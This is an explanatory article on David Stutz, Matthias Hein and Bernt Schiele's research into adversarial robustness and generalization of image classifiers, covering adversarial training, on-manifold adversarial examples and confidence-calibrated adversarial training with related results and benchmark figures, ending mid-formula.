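# Stutz, Hein and Schiele on adversarial robustness and generalization

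## Adversarial examples and the claimed conflict between robustness and accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although the correct label has not changed. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. A neural network that classifies more than 90% of ordinary test photographs correctly can fail on almost all of them when an attacker slightly alters the pixels, and it is often confident in its wrong answers. Robustness is the ability to withstand such changes. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether a classifier must lose some accuracy on ordinary images to become robust.

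David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele wrote two papers on the subject. Stutz and Schiele were at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, and Hein was at the University of Tübingen. Stutz was then a doctoral student, with Schiele as his main supervisor and Hein as his second. He included both papers in his dissertation, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2022).

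Stutz, Hein and Schiele argued in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018; appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019) that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019; appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020), they described a way to train a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on manipulated inputs, so that it can reject them.

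### Attacks and adversarial training

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make, usually all changes whose size is at most some epsilon. Size can be measured by the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, or the L0 norm, which is the number of pixels changed. If an attacker brightens four pixels of a grey image by 0.3 each, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the change measures 0.3 in L-infinity, 0.6 in L2, 1.2 in L1 and 4 in L0. An L-infinity limit therefore allows small changes to every pixel, while an L0 limit allows large changes to a few pixels.

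The standard defense is adversarial training (AT): make fresh adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big( \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big)$$

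Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of such pairs. The attacker adds a change $\delta$, which must lie in the threat model $\mathcal{S}$. The network's weights are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. For each image, the attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss the most. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the resulting loss over the data, and training adjusts the weights to make that average as small as possible.

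Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so adversarial training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point in the allowed set, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step has left the allowed set, the attack returns to the nearest allowed point, and then it steps again:

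$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects the result back onto the allowed set. The defense depends on this approximation, because a network trained only against weak attacks may fail against a strong one. Mądry and colleagues checked it by restarting PGD 100,000 times from random points around individual test images. The attacks ended at many different points but nearly always reached about the same loss, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the highest loss a gradient-based attack can find, though an isolated point with a higher loss could still exist.

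### What adversarial training costs, and where it stops

Adversarial training reduces generalization, meaning accuracy on unmodified test images from the same distribution as the training images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the widest network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version still classified only 45.8% of images correctly under a PGD attack.

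Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images more as the attack grew stronger. Their normally trained CIFAR-10 network scored 92.20%. Adversarial training with an L-infinity epsilon of 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255 lowered that to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57%, but raised accuracy under the strongest of these attacks from zero to 41.93%. Training on half clean and half adversarial images raised clean accuracy to 84.72% and lowered accuracy under attack to 37.56%. With very few training images, adversarial training could act as extra data and improve clean accuracy, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST. This advantage vanished as the training set grew.

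Protection also tends to end at the threat model used in training. A digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained at an epsilon of 0.3 lost its robustness abruptly just past 0.3. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Stutz and colleagues measured a 56.0% error rate for an adversarially trained classifier under the kind of L-infinity attack used in its training. Larger L-infinity changes and attacks in the other three norms raised the error rate to between 73.6% and 99.5%, even though the classifier could reject the inputs it was least confident about.

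Apparent exceptions, such as Mądry's digit classifier, which also seemed to hold up well against L2 attacks, need careful interpretation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that L-infinity training on MNIST can hide the gradients that attacks in other norms need, so that a gradient-based attack fails where a different kind of attack would succeed.

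The 2020 paper went after both problems. The 2019 paper had a narrower target: the idea that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

### A toy problem where accuracy costs robustness

Tsipras and colleagues argued for that idea using artificial data simple enough to allow proofs. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

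When $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03, each weak feature predicts the right label only about 51% of the time, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. The average is this accurate whenever $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$. A highly accurate classifier will therefore rely mostly on the average and give little weight to $x_1$, which is wrong 5% of the time.

Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.06. That barely touches $x_1$, whose values are +1 and −1. But it moves the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and the averaging classifier drops from above 99% to below 1%. The theorem extends this to every possible classifier. If its accuracy on clean data is at least $1-\delta$ (with $\delta$ now standing for an error rate), its accuracy under an L-infinity attack with epsilon of at least $2\eta$ is at most

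$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

At $p$ = 0.95 the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ gets 95% with or without an attack, so the bound is tight. More training data would not help, since the theorem covers even classifiers built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

The later dispute depends on this proof. Call a point typical if $x_1$ agrees with its label and odd if it does not. After the attack, a typical point of class +1 has $x_1$ = +1 and weak features that look like class −1, just like an odd point of class −1. The classifier can therefore get the attacked point right only by getting the odd one wrong. Odd points make up a share $1-p$ of the data, so a classifier with total error $\delta$ can be wrong on at most a fraction $\delta/(1-p)$ of them. It is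 then right on at most that fraction of the attacked typical points, which make up a share $p$ of the data. An error on a typical point adds less robust accuracy than an error on an odd point, so no other distribution of errors can exceed the bound.

To see how much of this carries over to images, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Normal training gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlate with the digit, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a threshold of correlation, much as in the toy problem. They also addressed human vision, an obvious counterexample because it seems both accurate and robust. They answered that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore.

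Tramèr and Boneh used the same toy data for the second problem and proved that no classifier can average less than 50% error across suitably sized L-infinity and L1 attacks. They cautioned that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

### Eighteen ImageNet models

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) provided the experimental half of the case in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* They tested 18 well-known networks from seven architecture families, all built for ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They attacked each network on images from the same set of 1,000 and searched for the smallest change that caused a misclassification. The larger this change, the more robust they considered the network.

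AlexNet, from 2012, was the most robust model but only 56.9% accurate. NASNet was the most accurate, at 82.7%, and the most vulnerable of the models on the frontier between robustness and accuracy. Su and colleagues fitted a curve to six of these frontier models, on which the change needed to fool a model decreases linearly as the logarithm of its classification error decreases. Halving the error would reduce the L-infinity distance needed to fool a model by about 0.02, roughly 60% of the distance needed to fool AlexNet.

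The frontier is weaker evidence of a conflict between robustness and accuracy than it looks. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more accurate and more robust, so among frontier models higher accuracy has to go with lower robustness. This selection produces the downward slope, but the logarithmic shape is a finding. The relationship is less consistent away from the frontier. One small MobileNet was only 59.1% accurate and still among the easiest to fool. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly more robust in L-infinity distance, and the deeper ResNets were also more accurate. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more for robustness than size does.

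Stutz and colleagues objected that comparing AlexNet with NASNet changes the architecture and the training recipe along with the accuracy, so it cannot isolate the effect of accuracy. Their experiments hold the model fixed and vary the number of training images. The trade-off reading persisted in the 2022 survey *A.I. Robustness*, which discusses Su's and Tsipras's studies together under the heading of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In the abstract of his dissertation that same year, Stutz again reported finding no inherent trade-off.

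### Does the toy adversary change the correct label?

Against the theorem, Stutz and colleagues raised a question of definition. They count $\tilde{x}$ as an adversarial example for an input with label $y$ only if the classifier gets it wrong and

$$p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \quad \text{for every other label } y'.$$

The probabilities are taken under the true data distribution, so someone who knew that distribution exactly and saw only the altered input would still consider $y$ the most likely label. Suppose every member of one class sits at 0 and every member of the other at epsilon. Moving a point from 0 to epsilon does not create an adversarial example, because the result belongs to the other class.

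They argue that the toy adversary does the same thing, using a version with one weak feature, $x_2$. By Bayes' rule, the first feature contributes a factor of $p/(1-p)$ to the odds in favor of the class it points to, and the second contributes $e^{2\eta x_2}$ in favor of class +1. With $p$ = 0.9 and $\eta$ = 3, a point of class +1 with $x_1$ = −1 and $x_2$ = 3 has odds of $e^{18}/9$, about 7.3 million to 1, in favor of class +1. If the adversary shifts $x_2$ by $2\eta$ to −3, the odds become about 590 million to 1 in favor of class −1, so −1 is then the best answer a classifier can give.

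That point is odd in the sense used above. The result at $\eta$ = 3 does not depend on this, but it does depend on $\eta$:

| $\eta$ | $x_1$ | Odds before the shift | Odds after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 7.3 million to 1 for class +1 | 590 million to 1 for class −1 |
| 3 | +1 | 590 million to 1 for class +1 | 7.3 million to 1 for class −1 |
| 1 | +1 | 67 to 1 for class +1 | 1.2 to 1 for class +1 |

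In the last row, $x_2$ moves from 1 to −1, but class +1 remains slightly more likely. If a classifier gets this point wrong, the point is a valid adversarial example even by the strict definition. The objection that the toy adversary changes the label is therefore correct only for some parameters.

It does hold in the case where Tsipras and colleagues most need their theorem. The many weak features together carry the same information as a single feature with mean $\eta\sqrt{d}\,y$, and their condition for 99% accuracy requires that mean to have magnitude at least 3. When the magnitude is exactly 3 and $p$ = 0.95, the shift changes the most probable label of more than 99% of points.

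The strict definition is awkward too, because under it a classifier that always picks the most probable label can never have an adversarial example, whatever the data look like. For this ideal classifier, the definition rules out a conflict between accuracy and robustness before anyone runs an experiment. The way Tsipras and colleagues count adversarial examples, with each input keeping the label it had before the attack, has some merit. An attacker who disguises a member of class +1 has not turned it into a member of class −1, and that difference would matter in a security system.

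Stutz and colleagues concede that their objection depends on their definition of an adversarial example, and that other definitions, including the adversarial loss that Tsipras and colleagues use, may lead to different conclusions. They also apply their definition only to inputs with nonzero probability under the data distribution and leave a more general version to future work. This restriction matters for photographs because their experiments indicate that ordinary attacks produce images with zero probability under that distribution.

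## Adversarial examples on and off the data manifold

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space with 784 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Realistic images vary in far fewer ways. Handwritten digits, for example, vary in slant, thickness, size and so on. Researchers therefore often assume that realistic images lie on a much lower-dimensional surface within the space, called the data manifold. A regular adversarial example is limited only in how much it changes the original image, so it may leave this surface. An on-manifold adversarial example must stay on the surface and keep its correct label.

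Stutz, Hein and Schiele argued that regular adversarial examples leave the data manifold, but that adversarial examples also exist on it. They also argued that resisting on-manifold examples is essentially the same as generalizing well, and that better generalization does not make a classifier easier to fool with regular adversarial examples.

### Ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Measuring the distance to the manifold requires knowing where it is. Stutz and colleagues therefore made a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 Google fonts. They shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each letter at random, which produced 1.12 million images. A font, a letter and six transformation numbers fully determine each image. The program that draws the images is differentiable, so a gradient method can search for the settings that produce the closest match to any given image.

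Stutz, Hein and Schiele attacked their classifiers with PGD at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.3. For each adversarial example $\tilde{x}$, they kept the font and letter fixed and searched for the transformation that gave the nearest image on the manifold, $\pi(\tilde{x})$. The distance to the manifold is $\|\tilde{x}-\pi(\tilde{x})\|_2$. The nearest image was almost always the original test image, so this distance was about equal to the length of the adversarial change, and the change was nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

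Nobody knows the true manifold of handwritten digits, so on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, Stutz, Hein and Schiele approximated it near each test image with the flat subspace spanned by the directions to the image's 50 nearest neighbors. Regular adversarial examples again left the manifold in a nearly perpendicular direction. Because this construction puts the test image on the approximate manifold by definition, they also tried centering the subspace on the neighbors' average. Regular adversarial examples still lay clearly further from the subspace than unmodified images did.

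The measurements show that attacks leave the manifold at nearly a right angle, but not that they favor the perpendicular direction, because random noise would also leave at nearly a right angle. In 784 dimensions, a random change has on average only 50/784 of its squared length, about 6%, inside any given 50-dimensional subspace.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, gave a theoretical reason to expect that direction. Suppose the expected loss $g$ is constant on the manifold around an image $x$, as it roughly is when a well-trained classifier has a loss near zero there. For any nearby manifold point $x'$, the mean value theorem gives a point $\xi$ on the line between $x$ and $x'$ such that

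$$0 = g(x') - g(x) = \langle \nabla g(\xi),\, x' - x \rangle .$$

As $x'$ approaches $x$, the direction of $x'-x$ becomes tangent to the manifold and $\nabla g(\xi)$ approaches $\nabla g(x)$. The gradient at $x$ therefore has no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves perpendicular to the manifold.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the loss is constant around every image. If it were, there would be no on-manifold adversarial examples nearby, but the same paper finds some. A loss that is only close to zero can still slope along the manifold. The argument also applies only at points on the manifold, and PGD's random start usually moves the image off it.

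More recent measurements by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, fit the general picture. They started from random noise, changed it until a network was more than 90% confident in a chosen class, and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images filled. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the images filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class filled about 10 by the same measure. If the region that a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, a short step off the manifold from a picture of a dog is likely to reach it. Across 18 networks, the images filled fewer dimensions for networks with higher robust accuracy, down to about 250 for the most robust. This is a correlation, and their causal explanation rests on a toy calculation with ellipsoids.

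### Attacking the latent code

An on-manifold attack changes the settings behind an image instead of its pixels. An encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers, the latent code $z = \mathrm{enc}(x)$. The attacker adds a change $\zeta$ to the code, and a decoder draws the new image:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta .$$

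Here $f$ is the classifier and $\eta$ is 0.3. The search works like PGD, except that the gradient also passes back through the decoder. On FONTS the decoder is the drawing program, so the attack looks for a combination of rotation, shear, scale and position that makes the classifier mislabel the letter.

For the other datasets, Stutz and colleagues had to learn a decoder, so they used VAE-GANs, which combine a variational autoencoder with a generative adversarial network. The encoder compresses an image into ten numbers, the decoder reconstructs the image from them, and a third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish reconstructions from real images. Training the decoder to fool the discriminator makes its images more realistic. A further penalty keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, and the attack keeps each number between −2 and 2 so that it stays within the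 range the decoder was trained on.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A decoder trained only on eights should draw only eights, which is how the attack is meant to preserve the correct label. On EMNIST, one attack removed the tail of an 8. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, another removed the collar of a pullover. These on-manifold examples were much harder to find than regular adversarial examples. On CelebA, where the classifier sorted celebrity portraits into male and female, the decoders were poor and most of the examples were not very realistic.

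*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimizes the latent code of the autoencoder in a pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. This favors smooth, coherent changes, which transfer well to networks the attacker has not seen. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) attributes the poor transfer of pixel attacks to the part of the change that points off the manifold, and suppresses it with operations as simple as resizing the image or reducing its bit depth. These operations only roughly approximate a projection onto the manifold. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) more precisely separates directions along the manifold from directions off it by using a diffusion model's gradients, and is accurate enough to move images that have left the manifold back onto it. A similar method could replace the 50-neighbor approximation if anyone repeated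 the 2019 measurements on photographs.

### On-manifold robustness and test error

Stutz and colleagues compared on-manifold robustness with generalization by training networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, five networks at each size. As the training set grew, both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The two were strongly related on FONTS and EMNIST and less so on Fashion-MNIST, which they attributed to the VAE-GANs producing examples too unlike real errors. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, because such images have nonzero probability under the data distribution and could appear in a test set.

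If so, training on them should improve accuracy. On-manifold adversarial training puts the latent attack inside the usual min-max problem:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta);\, w),\, y_n\big),$$

where $w$ are the classifier's weights and $z_n$ is the code of training image $n$. On FONTS this reduced test error substantially, most of all with few training images, and a learned decoder preserved the benefit. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA as the learned manifold got worse. Adversarially chosen shifts, rotations, shears and scalings, which need no learned decoder, restored it on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST and worked better than random ones.

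When Stutz and colleagues replaced the separate decoders for each class with a single VAE-GAN for all classes, some attacks turned one digit into another, even with $\eta$ reduced to 0.1. Training on these mislabeled images gave slightly lower accuracy than normal training.

Later work with better generators supports the practical claim. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, trained on pixel attacks and latent attacks together, using images that a generator could reproduce. This gave higher accuracy on normal images than standard adversarial training, with comparable robustness to pixel attacks. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) trained a detector of AI-generated images on examples made by perturbing a diffusion model's starting noise. This improved generalization much more than training on pixel attacks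 did. Much like FONTS, though, this is a favorable case, because the generator that supplies the adversarial examples also produced the fake images in the training set.

The claim that on-manifold robustness and generalization are the same thing goes a step further. Test error is an average over the distribution, while an attacker looks for the worst point near a given image. A classifier can make very few errors and still have one close to almost every image. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues made this point in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), where they used artificial data on high-dimensional spheres and found adversarial examples on the manifold.

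How close most points are to an error depends strongly on the number of dimensions. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of a sphere, and the errors form a single round cap, which puts them as far as possible from all other points. In 500 dimensions, half of all points on the sphere are still within 6 degrees of an error, compared with 43 degrees in 10 dimensions. Cutting the test error from one in a hundred to one in a million in 500 dimensions only increases the 6 degrees to about 12.

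The latent codes in the 2019 experiments had about ten numbers, so when the average error was low, most images were unlikely to have errors close to them. The close relationship that Stutz and colleagues found is therefore expected, but it may be much weaker on a manifold with hundreds of dimensions. Real images are also not spread evenly over a sphere. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), proofs of this kind rest on assumptions that realistic images violate, because each class is concentrated in a small region. Yet in its experiments, the average distortion needed to fool a classifier fell about fifteenfold as image resolution rose from 64 to 400. It is still unclear whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the networks.

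### Does higher accuracy cost robustness?

Stutz and colleagues ran regular attacks on the same series of networks. With normal training, the success rate barely changed as the training set grew and test error fell. In the first version of the paper, they called regular robustness "independent" of generalization. In the revised abstract, they claim only that the two are "not necessarily contradicting", although they kept "independent" in a section heading. They also used the weaker wording in their code release.

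The weaker wording suits the evidence better, partly because many of the attack success rates were close to their maximum. On simple fully connected networks, Stutz and colleagues found that the success rate stayed near 100% whatever the test error, and considered this an especially clear confirmation. But a rate that high has almost no room to rise, so it would not show an increase in fragility if better accuracy caused one.

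Stutz, Hein and Schiele also ran checks that avoid the ceiling on success rate. Two L2 attacks, including the Carlini and Wagner attack, which also tries to keep the change small, had lower success rates that again stayed roughly constant as test error changed. On CelebA, they also measured the average size of the adversarial change and came to the same conclusion. This measure is more informative than the success rate because the average can shrink even when every attack succeeds. It is still imperfect because their main attack stops at the first change that works, which need not be the smallest. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, transferring attacks from another network sometimes lowered the success rate from above 80% to 10% or less, which left little room for a further decrease.

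For small networks on small images, more training data made classifiers more accurate without making them noticeably easier to fool. This counters the comparison of AlexNet with NASNet, where accuracy and architecture changed together. But adversarial training still reduces accuracy, and that trade-off matters most in practice. For adversarially trained networks, Stutz and colleagues themselves found a clear relationship between test error and attack success. Weakening the training by stopping each attack at its first success improved accuracy but reduced robustness. So did mixing in on-manifold examples.

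Stutz, Hein and Schiele attributed the lower accuracy of adversarial training to regular adversarial examples lying off the data manifold. The network has to learn seemingly random noise patterns in addition to the actual task, which makes learning harder. A harder task should need more data, and on FONTS adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training.

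In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered a different account of the noise. They changed images slightly so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, labeled them with that class, and trained a new network on the result. The new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The changes must therefore contain information that predicts the class, even though people cannot see it. If adversarial training makes a network stop using such information, some of the lost accuracy may have little to do with the difficulty of learning noise, and more data might not recover all of it.

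### Later theory and current accuracy figures

Several theoretical papers have since supported the view that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is avoidable in principle. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem in which a single classifier is best for both accuracy and robustness given infinite data, but adversarial training reduces accuracy when data are limited. Adding unlabeled data removed most of this drop in accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness for Latent Models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021) proved for two simple statistical models that data with low-dimensional structure allow nearly optimal accuracy and robustness together. Their result is close to the argument of Stutz and colleagues, but it concerns much simpler models than neural networks.

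Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* that real images from different classes in standard datasets lie well over twice the usual epsilon apart, so some function could classify all of them correctly and robustly. This doesn't show that training can find a function that also does so on new images.

Results on CIFAR-10 have improved a great deal. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255:

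| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top leaderboard entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last row appears to be the best published pair of figures. It comes from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), and is not on the leaderboard. Both kinds of accuracy have risen together since 2018, which would be hard to explain if every gain in one required a loss in the other.

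Much of the improvement came from data. The top leaderboard entry used 300 million synthetic images. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller network on different proportions of diffusion-generated images. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, the network reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under PGD. With 90% generated images, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. This is good evidence that adversarial training mainly needs more data. They also varied a parameter that sets how much weight training gives to robustness. Raising it from 3 to 6 reduced clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 70.69%, so the loss in clean accuracy brought no gain in robustness.

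Defended networks are still less accurate than the best undefended ones, and the undefended network in the table is not among the best. It was also trained without synthetic images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the leaderboard's defended networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, networks defended under the L-infinity threat model were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was 17.47 points. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks were on average 5.85 points behind the best undefended classifier, which scores 99.5%. The network of Wu and colleagues trails it by 3.74 points. Researchers are still working to reduce the gap, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its own training method with nine others from the past five years.

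Robust accuracy may also have a limit below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the top leaderboard entry in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They predicted from the effect of larger networks and more data that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. In a small test, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer matched their original labels. So even at an epsilon of 8/255, some of the benchmark's adversarial examples do not meet the definition of Stutz and colleagues, which requires the label to be preserved.

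## How confidence-calibrated adversarial training works and what its authors measured

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) trains a classifier to have low confidence on attacked images, where confidence is the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. At test time, the classifier rejects inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold. It therefore doesn't have to give an attacked image its correct label, as the defended networks on RobustBench do.

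### Why low confidence might carry over to new attacks

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be highly confident in the correct label everywhere within epsilon of a training image. In an earlier version of their paper, *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection* (November 2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele pointed out that this doesn't teach the network what to predict beyond epsilon. High confidence in the original label cannot continue in every direction, because the label has to change somewhere between an image of a cat and an image of a dog. An attacker who goes just past epsilon may therefore find an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

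A uniform prediction, which gives every class the same probability, can continue outward without this problem because it is a reasonable answer for static and for an image halfway between two classes. Stutz and colleagues therefore expected that a network trained to reach the uniform prediction by the edge of the allowed set would keep making it beyond the edge and under attacks measured in other norms. They plotted the class probabilities of networks trained at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.03, about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Confident errors appeared beyond 0.03 with adversarial training, whereas with CCAT the probabilities became nearly uniform after a short transition and stayed that way.

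*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) had already studied such predictions. A ReLU network, the most common kind at the time, divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. As an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the class scores grow at different constant rates. The gap between the fastest-growing score and the others widens without limit, so the network's confidence approaches 100%, even if the input is meaningless. The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values are bounded.

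Hein and colleagues also proposed training networks to make uniform predictions on noise images and on the most confidently classified points near them. On CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on adversarially altered noise from 100% to 11% without increasing test error. It also reduced confidence on adversarial examples made from real test images, from 100% to 37% on SVHN and 63% on CIFAR-10, although the training had not included such examples. They had hoped for this reduction because the 2019 paper by Stutz, Hein and Schiele found that adversarial examples leave the data manifold. But on CIFAR-10, the remaining confidence distinguished attacked images from clean ones barely better than chance. CCAT applies the same idea directly to attacked images.

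### The training procedure

CCAT leaves half of each training batch unmodified, with the usual labels. It attacks the other half by searching for the change that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_{k \neq y}\; f_k(x+\delta),$$

where $f_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. Standard PGD instead minimizes the probability of the correct class. That is a poor way to attack a classifier that can reject inputs, because it may end at an image for which the remaining probability is spread over many classes. Such an image gets low confidence and the classifier rejects it.

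The network then learns a softened label for each attacked image. The target probability of class $k$ is

$$\hat p(k) = \lambda\, p_y(k) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, and $p_y(k)$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The weight $\lambda$ falls from 1 for an unchanged image to 0 for a change of size epsilon, and $\rho$ controls how quickly it falls. With ten classes and $\rho$ = 10, the targets are:

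| Size of change, as a share of epsilon | $\lambda$ | Target for the correct class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The target probability for the correct class falls very quickly as the change to the image grows. At an epsilon of 0.03, a change of one brightness level is 13% of epsilon and lowers that target to 0.32. At half of epsilon, the target for the correct class is only 0.001 higher than for each of the others. Training barely favors the correct label at that point, so protection against such changes has to come from rejection.

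The clean half of the batch is essential because, with only attacked images, most targets would be almost uniform and would do little to train the network to distinguish the classes. In the November version, results on SVHN and CIFAR-10 improved as $\rho$ rose to 10 and then leveled off. Stutz and colleagues also tried $\lambda = e^{-\rho\|\delta\|_\infty}$, which never reaches zero. With $\rho$ = 7, this worked better on MNIST against the attacks used in training, where epsilon was 0.3. At the full epsilon, this setting still gives the correct class a target of 0.21, about twice that of a uniform prediction.

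### A problem that adversarial training gets wrong

To show that the softened labels can prevent a loss of accuracy, Stutz and colleagues used a problem with only two inputs, 0 for class 2 and epsilon for class 1. A classifier can get both points right, but adversarial training fails on the rarer class, even when half of its training examples are clean. CCAT makes no errors if

$$\lambda(\epsilon) < \min\left\{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},\, \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right\},$$

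where $p_0$ is the share of the data at 0. The formula used on SVHN and CIFAR-10 always meets this condition, because its $\lambda$ is 0 at epsilon.

Suppose that 90% of the data are class 2 points at 0 and the other 10% are class 1 points at epsilon. The attack moves the class 2 points to epsilon, where adversarial training still labels them as class 2. Class 2 then outweighs class 1 there by 0.9 to 0.1, so the network learns to predict class 2 at epsilon and gets all of class 1 wrong. CCAT instead splits the 0.9 equally between the classes. This gives class 1 a total weight of 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 at epsilon, so the network predicts class 1 there.

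The proposition covers accuracy but not detection. In this example, the network is only 55% confident at epsilon, whether the input is a real member of class 1 or a point the attacker moved to epsilon. No confidence threshold can separate the two because they are the same input.

Stutz and colleagues suggested that such overlaps might contribute to the accuracy that adversarial training loses on CIFAR-10. This is unlikely, because Yang and colleagues later measured wide gaps between the classes. The proposition still shows that adversarial training can fail on an easy problem.

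### Scoring a classifier that can reject inputs

A classifier could avoid every error by rejecting every input, so the evaluation has to limit rejection. Stutz and colleagues chose the threshold $\tau$ on held-out clean images so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of those it classifies correctly. They call this a 99% true positive rate (99% TPR). The threshold does not depend on any attack. They gave every network they compared the same option to reject.

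They then adapted robust test error (RErr), the error rate when an attacker may alter every test image. In the November version, it is

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{E_{\text{clean}} + E_{\text{adv}}}{A_{\text{clean}} + A_{\text{adv}}}.$$

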